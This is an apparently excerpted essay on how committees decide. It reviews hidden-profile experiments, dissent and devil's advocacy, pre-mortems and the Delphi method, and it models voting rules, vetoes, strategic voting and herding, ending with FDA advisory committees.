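The classic experiment is reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). Students in groups of four chose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw all of that candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones, neither of which the other members saw. These groups could have recovered all the information by sharing what they had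 read, but only 18% chose the best candidate.

Discussion even made some private opinions worse. In groups whose partial information favoured one rival, private support for that rival rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. This fits the usual pattern of group polarization, but here the experimenters knew the best answer, and the students moved away from it.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons for the failure. First, a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If everyone who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Second, people tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

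Later experiments have repeatedly found the same failure. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that they found groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them.

Spending longer on facts that everyone already knows does not seem to improve a group's decisions. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Even when members share everything they know, the group may still decide badly, because people judge new facts in the light of their first preference. Experiments on this bias suggest that it alone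 would make almost half of groups fail to reach the best decision.

Experienced decision-makers did no better than students on a similar hiring task. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave it to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, eight (19%) chose the best candidate. The board members were fairly confident and satisfied, but neither feeling was related to whether they were right.

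### Written judgments and leaders who speak last

Asking members to write down their judgments before they talk should stop the first speaker from swaying everyone else, and it leaves a record of doubts that might otherwise disappear. But it does not solve hidden profiles by itself. The students and board members in these two experiments all recorded a private preference first, and most groups whose facts were scattered among members still chose badly. Stasser and Titus also had their students list everything they could remember about the candidates.

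But the other members never saw those lists. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 review, reports some evidence that trying to recall relevant information before a meeting makes people more likely to mention facts that only they know. This evidence is about sharing information, not reaching the right decision. Still, it seems sensible for members to write down their facts as well as their verdicts, and for the chair to circulate the facts first. This would take each member a few minutes of writing and reading.

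When a leader speaks last, the others have less reason to tailor their opinions to the leader's. Experiments by Flowers and Leana on directive leaders support this idea, but they varied the leader's whole manner, so they do not show how speaking order alone affects the quality of a decision. The rule is very easy to follow, but it would not help a cardiologist who stays silent because she thinks everyone has already heard about the strokes.

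### Sincere dissenters

Disagreement could help because a group that cannot agree immediately has to keep talking. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested this by asking groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each student first read part of the information about the candidates and recorded a preference. The researchers then formed the groups, so they could control who disagreed with whom.

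| Members' first preferences | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Nobody in the second row's groups started out with the right answer, but disagreement still seems to have helped by making the discussion more thorough. Groups with a dissenter mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% for groups that agreed from the start. In one group without dissent, the members mentioned no facts. They all announced the same preference and chose that candidate.

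Groups that disagreed also talked for longer, about 26 minutes on average compared with about 15 for the others. The difference between the first two rows was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the experimenters could not assign preferences entirely at random because they had to work with the opinions students already held.

A lone dissenter had much less success among the board members. When exactly one of the three preferred the best candidate, only 2 of 16 groups chose that candidate. One possible reason is that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their students that each held some unique facts, while Coffeng and colleagues did not tell the board members this. Someone who knows that colleagues have different information has a reason to ask about it, and may take an unexpected opinion as a sign that they are missing a fact rather than that the colleague is mistaken. This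 is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. Still, a chair could easily begin a meeting by telling the members who has read what.

### Assigned devil's advocates

A committee whose members all agree can ask one of them to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that this works as well as sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people who favoured low compensation in a legal case read arguments from three supposed fellow participants. Two agreed with them, and in some conditions the third argued for a high award. Some people were told that this was the dissenter's real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but people who read the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their initial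 position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced and found that sincere dissent worked better than devil's advocacy, even when people knew the advocate really held the assigned position. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth suggests that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending. These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, though, and having more ideas does not necessarily lead to a better choice.

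Research on decisions is more favorable to devil's advocates. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review found that they improved group decisions, although Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the extra structure, rather than the dissent, might be responsible. In a hidden-profile experiment, *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate decided better than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Coffeng and colleagues consider its sample of 25 groups too small for firm conclusions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan and a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer to finish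 their plans.

A related procedure has each member argue for a different option. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that it brought out more facts, both shared and unshared, but did not improve decisions. Coffeng and colleagues tried it with some of their board members and gave others a sheet for listing each candidate's strengths and weaknesses. Three of the 21 groups that used either procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used neither. The procedures added about two and a half minutes and made members feel more strongly that they had weighed the pros and cons. That feeling could do harm if it makes a board trust a decision that is no better. But with so few groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

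A larger experiment combined devil's advocacy with two other techniques and had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three each chose a job candidate by online chat. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to contribute and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The model was not told which candidate was best. Of the groups with the model, 56.5% chose the best candidate, whether it wrote to members privately or to the whole group, compared with 32.6% of the groups without it.

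Part of this gain may come from agreement rather than better information. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous. The groups that received public messages did mention more of the six private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, against 1.7 without the model), but the increase in the groups assisted privately was too small to distinguish from chance. Córdova and colleagues did not test the three techniques separately, so the devil's advocate may not have caused the gain.

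### Norms of criticism, pre-mortems and the Delphi method

A committee can expect criticism from every member instead of assigning it to one person. Tom Postmes, Russell Spears and Sezgin Cihangir tested this in 2001 by giving groups a warm-up task that encouraged either consensus or critical thinking, followed by a hidden-profile task. Groups with a critical norm made better decisions, while groups with a consensus norm placed more value on facts that all members already knew. The norm did not affect people who decided alone, so it seems to have changed how members treated one another's information. This is direct evidence about decision quality, but a norm created by a short exercise among students may not last through years of meetings between colleagues.

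In a *pre-mortem*, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, members imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. Because everyone is asked to find faults, nobody looks disloyal for naming one. It is also quick, and The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies* recommends spending ten minutes on it.

In the main experiment on pre-mortems, in 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence helps if the plan is bad, but the experiment did not test whether people became better at telling good plans from bad ones. A committee that requires a 90% chance of safety would wrongly refuse a product if a pre-mortem lowered its estimate from an accurate 93% to 88%. A fairer exercise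 would also ask members to imagine that they had refused the product and later regretted it.

The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with anonymous questionnaires. Experts give estimates, a coordinator reports the group's answers to them, usually with some of the reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Nobody knows which answer came from the most senior person, so rank and personality should matter less.

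In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi and found that it was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these studies asked students for numerical estimates, however, so the results may not apply to specialists judging whether a benefit justifies a risk. The rounds can also take weeks, although anonymity should reduce open quarrels.

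The result depends on what the coordinator passes on. In the drug example, all three members would first estimate 67%. If they saw only one another's numbers, they would see that they agreed and stop after the first round with the wrong answer. If they also saw one another's reasons, they would learn about the strokes, the liver tests and the missing patients.

### Measuring a shift in practice

A committee can find out whether discussion changes how much risk it accepts by asking members for their private judgments before and after each discussion. A drug panel, for example, could record each member's estimate of the chance that a product is safe and the lowest chance at which that member would approve it.

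| Member | Estimated chance of safety | Chance required | Private verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% → 95% | 90% → 90% | Approve → approve |
| B | 92% → 93% | 90% → 90% | Approve → approve |
| C | 85% → 91% | 90% → 90% | Refuse → approve |
| D | 84% → 86% | 90% → 85% | Refuse → approve |
| E | 70% → 80% | 95% → 95% | Refuse → refuse |

The panel then votes openly and approves the product by five votes to none. The forms show that three of the five would have refused it before the discussion, which the vote alone would not reveal. Majority voting alone therefore cannot explain the approval.

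Three members would have approved if everybody had changed only their estimate, but just two would have if everybody had changed only their requirement. So the panel reversed its decision because it became more optimistic about the product, not more tolerant of risk. Only D accepted a lower chance of safety than before. E voted to approve but still privately thought the panel should refuse, which suggests that E gave way to the majority.

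The members should also write down what changed their estimates. C's increase from 85% to 91% may be justified if C cites an analysis that B brought to the meeting, but E's increase from 70% to 80% is harder to defend if E can say only that the others seemed confident. The chair should keep the forms anonymous until after the vote, since members may change their answers if they expect colleagues to read them.

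*Process gains in group decision making* uses a similar baseline for hidden profiles, averaging the quality of members' decisions before discussion to estimate what the group would achieve without discussion. A panel whose cases have no known right answer cannot score quality this way, but it can track how often its decisions differ from its members' first verdicts, and in which direction.

Members may also change their minds because they have had longer to think. To allow for this, a panel could add a comparison without discussion, as in the 1962 choice-dilemma experiment. For a random sample of cases, it could ask members for a second set of judgments after an hour of quiet rereading and a third after the discussion. The change between the second and third sets would better measure the discussion's effect.

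## Voting rules, vetoes and unanimity

Changing the number of votes needed for approval can make a committee accept much more or much less risk, even if no member changes their mind. Take the five members who require chances of success of 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9 in ten, and suppose they agree that the real chance is 6 in ten. Three of them vote to go ahead, which is enough under majority rule. Under a *unanimity rule*, every member must consent, so the committee would refuse anything below the 9 in ten that its most cautious member requires. If any one member could go ahead alone, 3 in ten would be enough.

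These members disagree about how much risk to take. But the voting rule also matters when members want the same thing and sometimes misjudge whether a product is safe.

### How the rule changes the errors

Suppose that each of five members objects to an unsafe product with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.2. A member deciding alone would approve 30% of unsafe products and refuse 20% of safe ones. If the members judge independently and vote without talking, the committee makes these errors:

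| Approvals needed | Unsafe products approved | Safe products refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83.2% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.24% | 67.2% |

Majority rule approves fewer dangerous products and refuses fewer safe ones than a single member would. Requiring unanimity for approval almost eliminates false approvals, because all five members miss the danger only about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), but it also refuses two-thirds of the safe products.

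Whether unanimity is better than majority rule depends on how bad each error is and how many products are unsafe. If 100 of 1,000 products are unsafe, switching from majority rule to unanimity prevents about 16 false approvals but adds about 553 false rejections. Unanimity is then better only if a false approval is more than about 34 times as bad as a false rejection.

Even that figure overstates the case for unanimity, because the committee could require four votes instead. Requiring four votes is better than requiring three once a false approval is about 14 times as bad as a false rejection, and requiring five is better than requiring four only when it is more than about 130 times as bad. If a false approval is nine times as bad, as in some of the earlier examples, an ordinary majority is best.

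Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give a general formula for the best number of votes. In this example, the odds of safety are 9 to 1 before anyone votes. An approval multiplies them by 0.8/0.3 and an objection multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, so after k approvals out of five the odds are:

odds of safety = 9 × (8/3)ᵏ × (2/7)⁵⁻ᵏ

The committee should approve if these odds are higher than the loss from a false approval divided by the loss from a false rejection. Three approvals give odds of about 14 to 1 and four give 130 to 1, which is where the two cut-off points come from. Sah and Stiglitz also show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. If individuals are equally likely to make either kind of error, the increase should be about half that number.

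### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The case for majority voting goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With eleven members like those in the example, a majority approves only 7.8% of unsafe products and refuses 1.2% of safe ones. A unanimity rule refuses more safe products as the committee grows, because each new member might object by mistake, and with eleven members it would refuse 91% of them.

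These results depend mostly on the members judging independently. If all five members read the same test report and react to it in the same way, they always vote together. The committee then approves 30% of unsafe products and refuses 20% of safe ones under either rule, as a single member would.

Real committees probably fall in between. Suppose the members judge independently in half of cases and all react identically in the other half. Majority rule then approves 23% of unsafe products instead of 16%, and unanimity approves 15% instead of 0.24%. An organisation that adopts unanimity to prevent false approvals therefore needs to worry more about shared mistakes than one that uses majority rule.

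A unanimous vote may even be a reason for suspicion. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts that somebody may have captured, for example by bribing or intimidating the judges. A captured court and an honest one are hardest to tell apart when the judges are unanimous, so it can make sense to convict when some judges dissent and acquit when none do. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, had a rule of this kind.

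On the five-member committee, too, a divided vote can be better evidence that the product is safe than a unanimous one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that outside pressure will make all five members approve regardless of what they have seen. The odds of safety after a unanimous approval then fall from more than 1,200 to 1 to about 62 to 1. After a vote of four to one they stay at 130 to 1, because that pressure would have left no dissenter.

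### Approval in series and in parallel

An organisation can produce similar effects without a committee through the way it arranges individual reviewers. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two arrangements. In a *hierarchy*, a proposal needs approval from two reviewers in turn. In a *polyarchy*, either reviewer can approve it, so a proposal that one rejects can still be approved by the other.

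Suppose two reviewers make errors at the same rates as the committee members. In a hierarchy, where both must approve a product, they would approve 9% of unsafe products and refuse 36% of safe ones. In a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, they would approve 51% of unsafe products and refuse only 4% of safe ones. The outcomes differ only when the reviewers disagree. A product they disagree about is about seven times as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the hierarchy is better if approving an unsafe product is more than about seven times as bad as refusing a safe one.

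Combining the two can reduce both errors. Suppose two separate pairs of reviewers examine a product, and it passes if both members of either pair approve. This approves 17% of unsafe products and refuses 13% of safe ones, compared with 30% and 20% for one reviewer. The calculation assumes that the second pair does not rely on the first pair's report. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of this kind would make screening perfect, but the cost of reviewing prevents this.

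### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

Parallel approval can also arise by accident, when several people can each do something that affects everyone. If each person acts on an honest judgment, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

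Suppose five laboratories have each discovered a method that would be dangerous to publish, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they judge independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will publish, even if none of them is reckless.

A laboratory can protect itself by considering when its decision would make a difference. If another laboratory is going to publish anyway, holding back achieves little. Publishing changes the outcome only if the other four have all decided against it, which is strong evidence that the method is dangerous. If 90% of such methods are safe and the error rates are those in the example, a method that one laboratory judges safe and four judge unsafe has only a 14% chance of being safe. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the others to some extent.

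Vetoes create the opposite problem. If publication needs the consent of all five laboratories, the most pessimistic one decides, and the five will keep 67% of the harmless methods secret. Vetoes can still be justified, because some international bodies would have no members without them. Governments would refuse to join an organisation that could overrule them on important matters. But a veto that lets a member prevent an intolerable outcome also lets it block something useful through an honest mistake.

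### Why a member with a veto may ignore a warning

A person with a veto can also consider when using it would change the outcome. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that this can undermine a unanimity rule. In their jury model, the defendant is convicted only if every juror votes to convict, and is otherwise acquitted. A juror with evidence of innocence corresponds to a committee member who has seen a warning that a product is unsafe.

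Suppose that all five committee members require a 90% chance of safety to approve a product, and that one of them has seen a warning. That member's vote affects the outcome only if the other four approve, since otherwise the committee will refuse the product. If the others vote according to their own evidence, four approvals mean that all four have seen something reassuring. Four reassuring findings and one warning give a 99% chance of safety. The member should therefore approve, although the warning alone would have reduced the chance of safety to 72%.

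The other members can reason in the same way. But if they all approved regardless of what they had seen, their approval would provide no evidence about the product, so a member with a warning would be back at 72% and should object. Neither always ignoring a warning nor always obeying it is therefore a stable strategy.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own vote. In this example, members who have seen something reassuring always approve, and members who have seen a warning approve about 51% of the time. Approval from the other four is then just weak enough as evidence of safety that a member who has seen a warning puts the chance of safety at exactly 90% and is indifferent between approving and objecting.

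The next table compares *sincere voting*, in which members follow their own evidence, with the *strategic voting* just described.

| Committee and rule | Unsafe products approved | Safe products refused |
|---|---|---|
| Five members, majority, sincere | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| Five members, unanimity, sincere | 0.24% | 67.2% |
| Five members, unanimity, strategic | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Seven members, majority, sincere | 12.6% | 3.3% |
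| Seven members, unanimity, sincere | 0.02% | 79.0% |
| Seven members, unanimity, strategic | 13.9% | 39.9% |

Members of these committees have no reason to vote strategically under majority rule. A member's vote decides the outcome only if the others are evenly divided, and then the others' evidence is too balanced to outweigh the member's own.

With seven members, unanimity is worse than majority rule on both counts. Adding two members also raises the share of unsafe products that a unanimous committee approves, from 12.5% to 13.9%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that enlarging a jury that must be unanimous can likewise make it more likely to convict an innocent person.

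Strategic voting is reasonable by the members' own standard. If a false rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a false approval as a loss of 9, the five-member committee's average loss per product under unanimity is 0.61 with sincere voting and 0.47 with strategic voting. Strategic voting partly corrects a rule that is too strict for the members, though they would do far better with majority rule, where the average loss is 0.20. If they thought a false approval was 200 times as bad as a false rejection, they would have no reason to ignore a warning, because odds of 130 to 1 in the product's favour would not be enough for them. Strategic voting is most dangerous for an organisation that imposes unanimity because it fears false approvals more than its committee members do.

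### Do people really vote this way?

The reasoning is complicated, and few committee members are likely to work through it. Still, in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that people in a laboratory voted roughly as the model predicts under unanimity. They put people into groups of three or six, gave them private evidence and required either a majority or a unanimous vote for the equivalent of a conviction. When the vote had to be unanimous, a large fraction of people voted to convict even though their own evidence pointed to innocence.

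The groups' decisions fitted the model less well. Unanimous groups made fewer wrongful convictions than groups that used majority rule, as the traditional defence of unanimity implies. One reason might be that people differ in how strategically they vote, since a few people who always follow their own evidence can preserve much of the protection that unanimity is supposed to provide. If one of the five committee members did this while the other four voted strategically, the share of unsafe products the committee approves would fall from 12.5% to 5.7%.

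Later experiments also suggest that the model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but overestimates its size. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a higher standard of proof than earlier studies, found that people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict.

These results may also not apply to real committees, because experimenters usually tell participants exactly how reliable their evidence is, and no real committee knows that. Li and Suzuki (2015) therefore left out the probabilities in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*. Participants still seemed to vote strategically, so the effect does not depend on being able to calculate the odds.

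### Talking before the vote and asking for more evidence

Coughlan replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) that the model leaves out two important features of real juries. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree usually produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal. Coughlan's 1997 working paper analysed each feature separately and identified general conditions under which jurors have no reason to vote against their own evidence. If jurors vote according to that evidence under these conditions, unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule.

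After a mistrial, the prosecution can try the case again, so a dissenting juror does not necessarily set a guilty person free. A committee can create the same effect by sending a product back for more tests. Suppose that the tests always reveal the truth and that the delay does a twentieth as much harm as refusing a safe product for good. If the odds are 130 to 1 that the product is safe, a member with a warning should object, because the expected loss is 130 × 0.05 = 6.5 from delaying the product and 9 from approving it. If a refusal is final, the expected loss from refusing is 130, and the member should approve.

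If members report their evidence honestly in discussion and all require a 90% chance of safety, they will vote the same way. They will all approve after three reassuring findings and two warnings, which give a 93% chance of safety, and all refuse after two reassuring findings and three warnings, which give 60%. The committee therefore approves 16.3% of unsafe products and refuses 5.8% of safe ones, whether approval requires three votes or five.

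An experiment by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) supports this. The voting rule affected how people voted and what their groups decided when they could not communicate, but most of the differences between the rules disappeared when they could talk first. In those discussions, people largely shared what they knew, as participants did in the investment experiment by Bougheas and colleagues.

Discussion makes the voting rule unimportant only if members trust one another enough to be honest and apply roughly the same standard. Suppose one member of a five-person committee requires a 95% chance that a product is safe. Under a unanimity rule, after hearing three reassuring findings and two warnings, that member would veto a product that the other four want to approve. Under majority rule, the other four would outvote the cautious member, who would then have a reason to exaggerate a warning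 during the discussion. A bolder member could gain by not mentioning a warning.

A committee could also let its members choose between an ordinary vote against a decision, counted under majority rule, and a veto for decisions they could not accept. A member with a weak warning could then report it without blocking the product, and would have less reason to hide it. Any one member could still block a decision, so the committee would have to trust its members not to use the veto whenever they were losing.

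### Unanimity in real juries

Povilonis (2026) counts 49 American states in which a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit, and calls this "symmetrical unanimity". The exception appears to be Oregon, which allows an acquittal without unanimity. If the jurors cannot agree either way, the result is a *hung jury*. An approval committee with a unanimity rule usually works differently, because one objection is enough to refuse the product and the members who want to approve it cannot veto the refusal.

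Juries that must be unanimous hang more often than juries that can decide by majority, but still rarely. In *The American Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel reported that 5.6% of trials ended without a verdict where the law required unanimity, compared with 3.1% where it accepted a majority. If jurors voted independently and never changed their minds, most juries of twelve would hang. Twelve jurors who each favoured conviction with probability 0.9 would all agree to convict only 28% of the time. So discussion or pressure from the majority gets most dissenting jurors to change their votes, and the calculations that assume members never talk overstate how often a real committee with a veto would refuse safe products. They also overstate how well a veto protects against unsafe ones, because the majority can wear down a dissenter who is right.

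Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington tested how the voting rule affects discussion in *Inside the Jury* (1983). They showed the same murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve and required each jury to reach agreement among twelve, ten or eight members. Juries that didn't need unanimity deliberated for less time, and members of small minorities spoke less. This is a strong practical argument for unanimity, because a majority that already has enough votes can ignore the one person who noticed a problem.

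Feddersen was less convinced by that argument, telling Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Both views could be right if jurors under unanimity talk for longer but have more reason to be less candid, because one vote can block the verdict. The mock juries also had no correct verdict to find, so their longer discussions are not evidence of better decisions. An approval committee could require every member to speak before anyone votes, which might give minorities a hearing without giving each of them a veto.

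### Votes that decide and votes that advise

All these calculations assume that the committee's vote is final, but many committees only advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject. On a committee like this, a member's vote can matter even if it does not change which side wins, because a three-to-two result and a five-to-none result give the decision-maker different information.

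Suppose an official requires a 95% chance of safety and asks the five-member committee for advice. If the official hears only that a majority approved, the chance of safety is 98%, so the official should approve. But the chance is only 93% if the official hears that the vote was three to two, and the official should then refuse. A committee that reports only its conclusion can therefore lead a careful official to accept a risk they would have refused if they had known the full count. The count is reliable only if members did not copy earlier voters.

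Members of an advisory committee also have less reason to ignore a warning. They do not need to assume that everyone else has approved, because an objection changes the count however the others vote. However, members may overstate their objections if they think the official is too bold, or take less care because someone else will decide. Runyan found that groups took more risk when their decisions were only advisory, which is consistent with members taking less care.

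An advisory veto works only if the decision-maker respects it. If a chief executive goes ahead whenever only one of the five members objects, the committee has a four-vote rule in practice, whatever its charter requires. With independent members who vote sincerely, the company would then release 3.1% of unsafe products instead of 0.24%. That may be a sensible compromise, since the company would also refuse far fewer safe products, but outsiders who believed that each member had a veto would underestimate the share of unsafe products released by a factor of about 13.

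## FDA advisory committees as a precedent for expert approval of risky products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also takes advice that it is free to reject, but its outside experts discuss drugs in public. Each member's vote is recorded, so anyone can compare the vote with the agency's later decision. The records show what happened when the FDA changed how its committees vote, and how often officials accept a risk that their advisers would not. They cannot show directly whether discussion made a committee accept more risk, because they do not include what members privately thought before the meeting.

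### From the application to the vote

A company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug in the United States. The agency's staff decide many applications without outside help and call in a committee for difficult ones, such as a drug with conflicting trial results for a disease that has no other treatment. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes how the drug committees work. The FDA appoints the standard committee's 11 members for four years because of their expertise. One member represents consumers, and another represents the drug industry but cannot vote. The FDA can add specialists for a particular meeting, so a meeting usually has 6 to 18 voters and may have up to 30.

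Before the meeting, members receive briefing documents from the company and the FDA, covering the trial results, the proposed label and the plans for monitoring the drug once it is on sale. The briefing is less likely to favour approval because it comes from two sources. However, all the members read the same documents, so their votes are less independent than those in the simplest voting models.

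The meeting usually lasts a day. The company and the FDA's staff present their analyses, committee members question them, and the public can speak. The committee then discusses the FDA's questions and votes on some of them. The FDA posts a full transcript, often 300 to 500 pages long, on its website.

The public speakers are far from a balanced sample. According to HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval*, 82% supported approval and 11% opposed it. Among patients who had taken the drug and their relatives, support was 99%. These speakers know things about living with a disease that a trial may not measure, but people the drug harmed or did not help may be less likely to attend.

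The FDA also writes the questions. Its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends non-leading questions without double negatives. Typical questions ask whether the FDA should approve the drug or whether its benefits outweigh its risks, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). But for the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, the agency asked whether it should delay approval until more trial results arrived. A member who thinks a drug probably does more good than harm, but expects a trial due next year to settle the matter, could vote for approval on the usual question and for delay on this one. Both committees voted for delay, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results came in.

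The agency can do this because the law leaves the decision to its officials. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, defended this arrangement in 2023. He said that the committees exist to give advice, not to produce "gladiator votes", and that full-time civil servants should decide whether to approve a drug, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter on drug safety.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

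The two main studies seem to conflict on whether the FDA or its advisory committees are more cautious. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases the FDA was stricter. It departed more often when the committee was divided.

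*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes that could be compared, but when the two differed, the FDA was usually more permissive than the committee. Much of the contradiction between this study and the one by Zhang and colleagues comes from when each checked the outcome. Zhang and colleagues stopped after a year, while Daval and colleagues also checked outcomes as of November 2022. The table shows their figures for new drugs.

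| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a vote in favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a vote against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. After one year, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 73% of disagreements, almost the same share as Zhang and colleagues found. But committees vote for approval more than twice as often as against it, so the FDA has more favourable votes to overrule. Within that year, it was hardly more likely to overrule a favourable vote (15%) than an unfavourable one (12%).

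Over the following years, the FDA approved more drugs from both groups. Some of these approvals may have rested on new evidence that the committee never saw, and the agency rarely called the members back to review it. So the 67% does not mean the agency ignored a third of its advisers' warnings.

High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not prove that the committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know the staff's intended decision before each meeting. The FDA could record it, just as a panel can record its members' first judgments.

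### From voting in turn to voting at once

Until the summer of 2007, committee members voted aloud, one after another, and often gave their reasons. Suppose five members each require a 90% chance of safety to approve. As in the earlier voting examples, the odds of safety start at 9 to 1, a reassuring finding multiplies them by 8/3, and a warning multiplies them by 2/7. If the first two members approve, the third can infer that both saw something reassuring, which raises the odds to 64 to 1. Even if the third member then sees a warning, the odds fall only to about 18 to 1, or 95%. The third member therefore approves regardless of their own finding, and so do the fourth and fifth.

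This is *herding*, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence, and it can happen even when nobody is timid or eager to please. The unanimous vote reflects only two people's evidence. In this example, the committee would unanimously approve 9% of unsafe products, compared with 0.24% if all five members voted at the same time on their own evidence.

The example leaves out the hours of discussion before a real vote. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) estimated how much herding took place on the drug committees by using the change from voting in turn to voting at the same time, which left members no earlier votes to follow. In their model, some members rely only on their own assessment, while others also take account of the votes already cast. They estimated that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if the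 earlier votes pointed the other way, but that only 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. That is about one vote on a committee of 11, enough to change a close result but not to create most of the large majorities.

Urfalino and Costa also doubted that pressure to conform explained most of the agreement. They found that 17 of 38 votes between January 2005 and July 2007 were unanimous, and thought the experts had usually just reached the same conclusion.

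They were more concerned that members who voted aloud could be answering different questions. In February 2005, a committee considered whether the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn the year before, could return to the market. Seventeen of the 32 members said yes, but one meant only at a lower dose and another meant only for children, and the committee had not been asked about either condition. Without those two votes, the drug would not have had a majority. At another meeting that year, a member changed a no vote to yes because colleagues had already stated the reservation that led to the no.

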